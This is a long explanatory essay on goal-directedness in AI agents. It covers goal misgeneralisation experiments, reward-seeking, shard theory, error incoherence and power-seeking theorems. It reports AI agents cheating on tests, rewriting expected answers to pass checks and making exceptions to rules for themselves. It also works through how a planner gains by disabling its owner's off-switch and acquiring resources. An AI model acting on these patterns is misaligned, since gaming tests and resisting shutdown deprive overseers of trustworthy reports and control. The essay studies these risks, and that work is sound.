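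Everitt and colleagues tested each model separately on the parts of a task to estimate how well it would do if it fully used its abilities. In the tower task, each measurement of a block had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height, and the model could measure as often as it liked. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error. They first asked models only to estimate the height of one block, then used the models' errors to simulate how tall a tower each should be able to build.

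The model had three other tasks. In one, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it had to build those towers while 20 percent of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last combined all of this with noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measurement. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

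GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given specification, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The length of the text didn't explain it either. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of each model. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built better towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed. It built worse towers when told that its answer didn't matter.

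These results bear on whether models have set points in their weights. Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly a model pursued the goal in its prompt, and they note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be accepting a shorter tower to meet a second, unstated target. It might also be following a habit of measuring once and moving on, and the score isn't enough to tell which.

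The measure doesn't separate planners from reflex agents either. A thermostat always applies its one rule as well as it can, so it would score close to 1. All eight models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

### Holding a quantity near its target

The most direct test gives a language model the thermostat's own job. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the level then changed by

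new level = old level + amount added + random change

The random change was a whole number from −5 to 3, so the level fell by 1 per step on average if the model did nothing. The model could not subtract, so it had to wait for an excess to wear off. It earned 1 point for each unit it added. Whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose showed the model these scores separately at every step, along with the full history. They ran 10 episodes per model.

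A reflex agent can do this job with one line of code that adds the difference if the level is below the target and otherwise adds nothing. Maximising the amount added is a very bad strategy. A model that starts at the target and adds 10 at every step will be about 180 units too high after 20 steps, and will then lose 1,800 points in a step that earns it 10.

Both models largely succeeded with a single level but did much worse with two levels that varied independently, although applying the same one-line rule to each would still have worked. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that both models often drove one of the levels far beyond its target, and that one model added larger and larger amounts. Sometimes a model stopped correcting one of the levels. Some episodes went well to the end, and many others went well for tens of steps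 before the model changed its behaviour. It usually did not recover after that, even though the record was still far shorter than the model could handle.

Two further tests had mixed results. In one, the models harvested a resource that regrew faster when more of it was left. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow and then harvested too little, often in a needless repeating pattern, while Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much but did not exhaust it. In the other, the models divided their effort between two goals with diminishing returns. Both models tended to pursue one goal and neglect the other, though they did considerably better with an explicit hint to balance the two.

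Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that the failures resemble those of runaway optimisers, and they suggest several possible causes. Training may have made unlimited maximising a default that models return to when a task becomes confusing. Or a model may start continuing the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the level. After additions of 5, 6 and 7, for example, 8 is a natural continuation for a text predictor, whatever the level is. A reflex like this would look like maximising without any hidden objective. It would also account for the needless repeating patterns, which maximising doesn't explain.

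To distinguish the two explanations, the program could delete a model's past actions from the record after the model has begun to run away, leaving the instructions, the current level and the target. If the model was copying its past actions, it should go back to correcting the level. If it had switched to maximising because two targets confused it, it should sooner or later run away again, even if the program kept deleting its past actions. This experiment would cost little to run on the models of 2026, since each episode is only 100 short exchanges of text.

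## How each kind of agent carries its objective into new situations

Three hypothetical heating systems all learned to keep the same house at 20 degrees. It was 5 degrees outdoors on every evening of their training, and the heater could keep the house at most 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors. The first system is a reflex agent with the rule "at four o'clock, run the heater at three-quarters power". The second is a feedback controller with integral action, and the third is a planner that can also shut vents and send messages. All three produce the same temperature in that house, but they behave differently once someone installs copies elsewhere.

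The reflex agent repeats its behaviour whether or not the usual outcome follows, so in a town where it is 15 degrees outdoors, it still adds 15 degrees and heats the house to 30. The feedback controller and the goal-directed optimiser hold the house at 20.

If a fuse blows and the heater loses power, the controller keeps calling for more heat but gets none, because its corrections work only while its actions have the same effect as before. If the heater's effect were reversed, those corrections would increase the error. The planner finds a new way to reach its goal by messaging an electrician.

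The planner's resourcefulness can also do harm. In the training house, everybody slept in the room with the thermometer, so "keep the bedroom warm" and "keep the thermometer's room warm" called for the same actions. Suppose the family in another house sleeps down the hall from the thermometer, and the heater is too weak to warm both rooms. A planner that learned the second goal will shut the vents to the bedroom. The other two systems would leave the bedroom cool but would not act to make it colder.

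"Risks from Learned Optimization", the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, predicts that a system that searches would keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations. A learned controller that doesn't search seems more likely to become incoherent outside its training conditions, so that no simple objective explains what it does. Demski agreed with this in a discussion with one of the paper's co-authors, but called it a low-confidence argument. He thought training could well produce controllers that stay coherent and steer toward the wrong thing, perhaps like the guided missile in his example.

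### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments on this question with deep reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. They contrasted it with a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

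In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Researchers trained a network on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

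The agent did miss the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests that such a small advantage might come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

One could describe the agent as trying to reach the end of the level or as simply running right. Both descriptions fit everything it did in training and after the coin was moved, but other changes to the level would distinguish between them.

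| Change to the level | Reflex: run right | Goal: reach the end wall | Goal: get as far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved to the middle | Runs past it | Runs past it | Runs past it |
| End wall made permeable | Runs through | Stops at the wall | Runs through |
| Route to the end first leads left | Gets stuck | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |

Langosco and colleagues made the first two changes. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not trying to reach the wall. It could still be a reflex agent or a planner that tries to get as far right as possible. The leftward detour would distinguish between them, since only the planner has a reason to go left.

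Like the Sokoban network, this network estimates its future reward. The estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. So the estimate had come to depend on the wall, while the character moved right regardless of the coin.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem, making the agent pursue the coin much more reliably.

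In a second game, the agent picked up keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a level trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A planner with even a rough model of the game would not do this, but an agent that heads for anything that looks like a key would. (The language model that sometimes fetched a useless key in a grid may have had a milder form of the same habit.)

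*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why the training levels did so little to discourage the habit. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests, so it earns almost as much reward as it could. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys before it opens the chests. Levels with many keys therefore have higher regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. A training method that looks for high-regret levels would favour them, even if they were rare.

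In a third experiment, the agent had no position to memorise. It learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then placed in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures in quite different systems. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then introduced a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

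Here the agent behaves like a feedback controller that keeps its distance from the partner close to zero. The agent steered round obstacles and corrected its course, so it was not replaying a fixed path. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A controller would get stuck like this if the flip reversed its vertical corrections, though the flip might disrupt a planner just as badly.

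Other examples look more like reflexes. In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster ran into it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. An agent that trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

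The researchers also showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had two unknowns, and the model in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. Gopher coped well with one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question first when there were none, such as "What's 6?"

An agent can also create the new situation through its own actions. One agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While it was still bad at chopping, improving always increased its reward. Once it was skilful, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less.

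Shah and colleagues say that a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents that goal. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore includes reflex agents and controllers, and none of their examples requires a planner. They also point out that they designed many of the examples to produce failures, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen on their own.

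### The maze network and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which had seen cheese only in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. They tested it on about 5,200 mazes in which it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner.

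The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. Three measurements of each maze predicted its choices with 82.4 percent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the paths divide, which helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps to the cheese. A planner that counted steps would ignore straight-line distance, since cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. The cheese seems to attract the network more when it is closer in a straight line.

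The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that tracked where the cheese was. They copied these channels' values from one maze to another at 200 decision points. The network's preferred move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

They could also redirect the network by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values. Setting a value to 5.5 often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This is a little like turning a thermostat's dial, but the edit worked poorly for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

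The two attractions were also somewhat independent. Mini and colleagues could weaken the pull of the cheese, strengthen the pull of the corner, or do both at once. They conclude that the network has several goals, each dependent on context. Their experiments explain much about where the network goes but not how it finds a route, so they leave open whether it plans.

### Does an agent pursue its reward?

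The CoinRun agent learned to run right although nobody rewarded it for running right. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had made a general argument about such cases. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming what the policy pursues. The simplest policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows why:

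change in θ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is the step size. Suppose a policy turns the heater on with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so the probability is 50 percent. The policy turns the heater on and receives a reward of 1. With α = 0.4, θ rises to 0.2 and the probability to 55 percent. The reward has made the action more likely, but nothing in the calculation gives the policy a representation of reward.

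Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing a task to finishing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting away rubbish. Training strengthens whatever made the robot pick up rubbish, such as recognising a wrapper and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button delivers reward, but it hasn't been trained to act on that thought. If it already cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train that concern away.

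Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. In CoinRun, this included the coin, the wall and running right. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which scores an agent, from a target state, which the agent acts to bring about.

Turner's argument belongs with shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences that particular situations set off. In simple form, the score of an action is a sum of votes whose weights depend on the context:

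score(action) = Σ weight_i(context) × vote_i(action)

The maze network fits this well. If it gives the cheese a weight of 8/d, where d is the straight-line distance to the cheese in squares, and the corner a weight of 1, it will go for the cheese when the cheese is less than 8 squares away and for the corner otherwise. These numbers are invented, but the resulting pattern resembles the network's behaviour in the mazes.

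Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In a system with "clean" goal-directedness, the goal is stored in one place and a general reasoning engine works toward it, so changing the goal redirects the whole system. In a system with "messy" goal-directedness, aims, skills and habits are tangled together. People are often messy in this sense, as when someone takes a biscuit because the jar is there. Carlsmith thinks local habits suit a narrow range of familiar tasks because they are fast, while explicit reasoning suits a wide range of tasks.

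Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Turner in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, the policy "do what I expect to earn reward" will tend to earn more reward than "try to complete the task", so training should favour the first policy over time. Another commenter added that reward and the intended task nearly always differ a little. For example, when people rate an AI's answers, the AI can usually get slightly better ratings by considering what the raters will like.

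The disagreement depends a good deal on which tendencies the network has when training starts. Suppose the tests for a coding task wrongly fail 5 percent of correct solutions. A tendency to solve the task earns reward 95 percent of the time, and a tendency to do whatever passes the tests always earns it. If each round of training multiplies a tendency's influence by its average reward, the second grows relative to the first by a factor of 1/0.95 per round, or about 170 over 100 rounds. The second would catch up after about 270 rounds even if it started with a millionth of the first's influence, but it would never gain any influence if it started with none.

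Turner had mainly considered agents that learn from scratch and so have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Partly for this reason, Turner considered reward-seeking more likely by late 2025 than in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

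Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give three rival explanations for why an agent could score as well as possible in training. It might seek reward, it might want something later and see that a high score will help, or it might have a patchwork of motives that together cover every training task. One reason they give to doubt the patchwork is that training strengthens the more general motive whenever the agent meets a new kind of task for which it has no suitable motive but knows what would earn reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means.

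Mallen and Shlegeris accept that developers might score their models in only a handful of ways, in which case a separate motive for each could be enough. They also don't expect training to fully maximise reward. The case for reward-seeking is therefore strongest for a model trained heavily on many different tasks with imperfect scoring.

### Agents that cheat

Agents on realistic tasks can often score well without doing the work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. It used an automated monitor to read each run, and the monitor may miss cases, so the true rates could be higher than those AISI reports. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. In some of these cases, agents solved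 a task with information they were not supposed to have.

The models often seem able to identify the rules they break. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in a hacking exercise and then took them anyway, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

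These observations don't explain why the models cheat. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a more informative case, a model studied by Anthropic researchers that tried to exploit flawed scoring in coding tasks but behaved as intended in ordinary chat. An agent that cared only about reward would have no reason to treat the two differently, unless the scoring of chats had no flaws it could exploit. The case fits the shard picture better, in which the context of a coding task triggers a tendency to cheat.

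Mallen and Shlegeris also think that many current models probably don't learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned them more reward in training, because the models never tried them. A model searching for the highest possible score might have found more of these cheats.

Most cheating of this sort also doesn't meet Turner's definition of reward-seeking. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may be seeking the reward or may have learned that finishing a task means passing the tests. Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude in stages to rewrite its own reward function, and Claude almost never did so.

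A more direct test would give agents a choice between finishing a user's task for a recorded score of zero and getting full marks while plainly leaving the task undone. A reward-seeker would choose full marks in every setting, including coding and customer service, while an agent with a patchwork of tendencies would probably do so only in some. Current evidence weakly favours the patchwork.

### Consistent errors and inconsistent ones

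Reward-seekers, planners with the wrong goal and the CoinRun agent all go wrong in much the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of the error of language models is consistent like this, and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose three heating systems each try to reach 20 degrees on three nights.

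| Temperatures reached | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 17, 20, 23 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 16, 18, 20 | 4 | 2.7 | 40% |

The researchers call the last column error-incoherence. To calculate this share, they ran each model at least 30 times on the same question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula for probabilities. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

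Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this by itself, but the pattern also held across different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate on average as shorter ones, though their errors were considerably less consistent.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent or about the same, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step to the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the networks improved faster at identifying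 the right target than at moving toward it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues think that variance tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. For example, if each action adds an independent random error with variance σ², the total variance after 100 actions is 100σ². If the agent removes half of its accumulated error before each action, the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.3σ². An agent with good feedback can therefore work for a long time without its errors building up.

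They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The results only partly support this, because error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error, which can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, total error drops from 12 to 3, but the incoherent share rises from 25 to 67 percent.

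The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the training objectives matched them reasonably well. They expect bias to dominate where developers have specified the objective badly, for example by giving full marks for cheating. They tested language models from 2025 and did not investigate why the incoherence grows.

Consistent behaviour also doesn't show which kind of agent produced it. Gopher's superfluous question is a consistent error that an agent can make without having a goal. A planner with a wrong goal might warm the thermometer's room by running the heater one night and by shutting vents the next. Its actions would vary while the outcome stayed the same, so tests have to measure outcomes. The software tests come closer to this than the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied.

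### Matching the remedy to the failure

Inconsistent errors are the easiest to reduce by repetition. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment can't go back and average over other attempts. It needs checks between actions so that it can correct a mistake before the next action builds on it.

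Averaging would not help the CoinRun agent, because it runs past the coin each time. An agent with a reflex like this needs training in which following the cue does not always lead to the right outcome, as in the 2 percent of levels where the coin was placed at random. But the developers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the Covid pandemic and so learned to book restaurants. Few people would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. *CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the new levels without reward information and went for the coin.

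A feedback controller usually needs a check that its actions affect the world as expected. If the room gets colder as the heater's power rises, an alarm can switch the system off, or a second level of control can reverse the controller's corrections. If the set point is wrong, people may be able to reset it, as the researchers partly did using the maze network's cheese channels.

When a planner has the wrong goal, its developers have to notice the error and change the goal, because training the planner to be more reliable or better at finding new means would make it more harmful. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several candidate goals that all fit the training and having the system ask a person whenever those goals conflict. The planner in the second house would then ask before shutting the bedroom vents, because "keep the bedroom warm" and "keep the thermometer's room warm" call for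 different actions there. Such a system may ask too often to be useful if it has many candidate goals.

The remedy for cheating depends on what drives it. If agents are after reward, better tests would help, because cheating would no longer be rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention changing the instructions during training so that they permit whatever the scoring rewards. An agent that exploits a flawed test is then following its instructions, and the training doesn't teach it to disobey. If particular situations set off the cheating, developers have to train the habit away in those situations, and better scoring elsewhere may achieve little. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and very different results afterwards, so developers can't choose between these remedies by looking at training scores.

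## Whether power-seeking follows

A planner with the wrong goal would be much less dangerous if people could always switch it off. But most planners would achieve less if someone switched them off, which gives them a reason to prevent it, whatever their goal is. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) attributes this argument to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who thought that most highly capable AI systems would try to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals.

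The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent compares plans by their predicted outcomes.
2. Its objective concerns the world beyond its immediate task.
3. Its horizon is long.
4. Power helps with most objectives of this kind.
5. Power is within the agent's reach at an acceptable cost.

| Premise | Reflex agent | Feedback controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares plans | No | No | Yes |
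| Objective concerns the wider world | May have no objective | No, only what it senses | Depends on the objective |
| Long horizon | No | No, it acts on present and past errors | Depends on how far ahead it predicts and scores |
| Power would help | Sometimes | Often | Usually |
| Power is within reach | Only if one of its rules happens to obtain it | Only through its own equipment | Depends on its available actions |

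Only the planner can satisfy all five conditions, and only the first holds for it by definition. Power would often help a thermostat too, but a thermostat cannot act on this fact.

A reflex agent can still gather resources if training rewarded it for doing so, as the game-playing agent that collected useless keys did. But it will gather only the kinds of things its rules cover, and it won't invent new ways to get them.

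### What a generator is worth

Suppose a planner wants to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees on as many of the next 100 days as possible. Each day there is a 1 percent risk of a failure that ends the heating for good. If r is the daily risk and H is the horizon in days, the planner expects

good days = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)^H

A generator would cut the daily risk to 0.1 percent.

| Horizon | Good days without generator | Good days with generator | Gain |
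|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 10 days | 9.47 | 9.95 | 0.48 |
| 30 days | 25.8 | 29.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 days | 62.8 | 95.1 | 32.3 |

With a horizon of 100 days, the planner should be willing to give up as many as 32 good days to get the generator. With a horizon of one day, it should be willing to give up only about 13 minutes of a good day. If getting the generator means giving up one good day, the planner will do so when its horizon is 15 days or more.

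The set point doesn't remove the planner's incentive to seek power. No day can be better than one at 21 degrees, but the planner still gains by making later days at 21 degrees more certain. The premise about the wider world also requires less than it seems to. The objective only has to depend on something that power can secure, such as the temperature of one room in three months.

A modest target limits how much power is worth having, provided the time horizon is limited too. A second generator that cut the risk to 0.01 percent would add 4.4 good days over the 100 days, and a third that cut it to 0.001 percent would add less than half a day. If each generator means giving up one good day, the planner acquires two and stops. But if the planner counts good days without a time limit, the expected total is (1 − r)/r, which is 99 days without a generator, 999 with one and 9,999 with two. Each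 further generator is worth ten times as much as the one before.

The calculation is the same whatever might stop the heating. If the 1 percent is the chance that the owner will permanently switch the system off, disabling the switch is worth as much to the planner as the generator was. People can change this by writing the objective so that a day also counts as good when the owner wants the heating off, because the planner then loses nothing by leaving the switch alone.

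Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result about resources. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, and a planner divides its resources among them and scores only the final state. Extra resources add options without removing any, so they can't lower the best score the planner can reach. They conclude that the planner will take any resources it can get unless its objective gives it a specific reason not to.

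They call an action a "cheap lunch" if it uses some resources but eventually replaces them, like building solar panels that later generate as much energy as it took to make them. They show that a planner can take such an action in a region it doesn't care about without lowering its score, as long as it uses only resources its main plan has left over. This result alone shows only that taking the resources doesn't harm the planner. The planner benefits only if its best strategy requires them, and a heating planner with two generators and plenty of fuel may have no use for the neighbour's forest. The planner in this model also knows exactly what each action will do, so it never has to consider that trying to seize something might fail and leave it worse off.

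The model also predicts that such a planner will trade with people only while trade brings in more than taking the same resources by force or other means.

### Counting end states

The planner in the generator example has one particular objective. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about how many objectives would give an agent a reason to keep its options open. The main idea is a counting argument.

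Suppose a heating system can shut down for good or stay on. Shutting down leads to one end state, while staying on lets the system later settle into any of three others, such as heating the bedroom, the kitchen or the whole house. Suppose also that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the system aims only to maximise its average reward in the long run. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three quarters of the time. If staying on led to 1,000 end states, it would be best 99.9 percent of the time.

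Whether a system seeks power also depends on its horizon. A system that optimises only for the next state compares the reward for being off with the reward for being at the junction. Each reward is a single draw from the same distribution, so shutting down is optimal under half of all objectives.

The theorems don't require rewards to be drawn at random. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other end state turns each of those six into an assignment that favours staying on. There are three possible swaps, so 18 assignments favour staying on.

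Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and only the long run matters, the off state has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

They apply the theorems to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left leads straight to a "game over" state, while going in any other direction leaves thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's usual scoring. They conclude that agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

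The theorems cover optimal agents in fully observable worlds with finitely many states. They also establish more about where an agent ends up than about how it gets there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most objectives.

Counting all 24 assignments equally is a further assumption, since designers don't choose rewards at random. Those who want a system to accept shutdown will aim for one of the six assignments that favour it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that creates no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The count shows that a careless choice is likely to favour staying on, but not how often careful designers will fail.

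### Agents that settle for good enough

A satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome above some threshold instead of looking for the best, shuts down no more often than the maximiser in this example. Suppose it accepts any end state with a reward of at least 6 and chooses at random among those it accepts. With rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1, it accepts two end states. Shutdown is one of them in half of the 24 assignments, and the satisficer then chooses it half the time, so it shuts down a quarter of the time overall, as the maximiser does. If the threshold is 3, it accepts shutdown in three quarters of the assignments and then chooses it a third of the time, which is again a quarter overall.

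An agent that always picks the worst end state also stays on three quarters of the time, and so does one that picks an end state at random and steers toward it. All these procedures choose between end states using, at most, their rewards. But a Pac-Man player that chooses its *actions* at random soon runs into a ghost, because staying alive takes a long series of suitable moves. An agent therefore has to be able to steer toward the outcome it picks, even if that outcome is not the best one.

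*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) explains these results by retargetability. Suppose a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other changes the choice from A to B, and five of the six settings lead to B. This makes the procedure retargetable, even though it doesn't optimise anything. A "stubborn" procedure that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable.

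Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains, but no setting makes it prevent someone from cutting the power. A planner that takes its objective from a prompt is more broadly retargetable, since a new objective can change both how warm it keeps the room and what it does about the power switch. This flexibility also makes the planner useful, because people want a system that can take on many different tasks.

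Whether this argument applies to trained agents depends on whether the training process is retargetable, meaning that if researchers change the reward, training produces a policy that pursues the new one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, discusses the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to explore many rooms. If an algorithm explores so poorly that its agents never leave the first room, rewards placed deeper in the game can't redirect them. Turner warns that highly retargetable training processes may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

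A training process can be easier to redirect than the agent it produces. In the CoinRun experiments, moving the coin in a few training levels changed what the agent learned to pursue, but moving it after training mostly failed to redirect the agent. A trained network also may not pursue its reward at all, as Turner himself later argued, so a theorem about what rewards favour may not describe the network's goals.

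Researchers can measure some of the effects of training instead of inferring them from the fraction of possible rewards that favour power-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make particular traits more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could show whether a given training process makes power-seeking more common.

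### When power is useful and when agents pursue it

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue whatever is useful in this way. The generator example illustrates the difference, since a generator would help the thermostat and the planner equally, but only the planner might get one. Even an agent that compares plans might not seek power, either because it reasons badly or because the drawbacks of getting it would outweigh the benefits.

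Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Gallow's warning against defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Power is then useful by definition, so calling it useful doesn't help us understand real choices, where power usually requires giving something up.

Tarsney therefore defines an agent's power in terms of which lotteries over final outcomes it can choose, without reference to its goals. To represent ignorance about those goals, Tarsney gives the agent a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. One option can then offer more power than another in four ways.

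| What the more powerful option offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Everything the other option offers, and more | More than half |
| More than the other option in every direction | Certain |
| At least as much, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half |
| More in every direction, after relabelling | More than half |

"More in every direction" means the agent can always do a little better, whichever outcomes it prefers. Money and energy might come close to this, because they help with many goals. Staying in operation usually satisfies at least the first row, because an agent that is off gets a single lottery, which it could normally also get by staying on and doing nothing.

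These results imply that an agent will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get an option that offers more in every respect.

Tarsney proves that when each option gives up something the other offers, as in most real choices, no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 will choose A, for an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 will choose B, for 1/2 rather than 1/3. To predict the choice, we need to know whether most outcomes or only a few would satisfy the agents.

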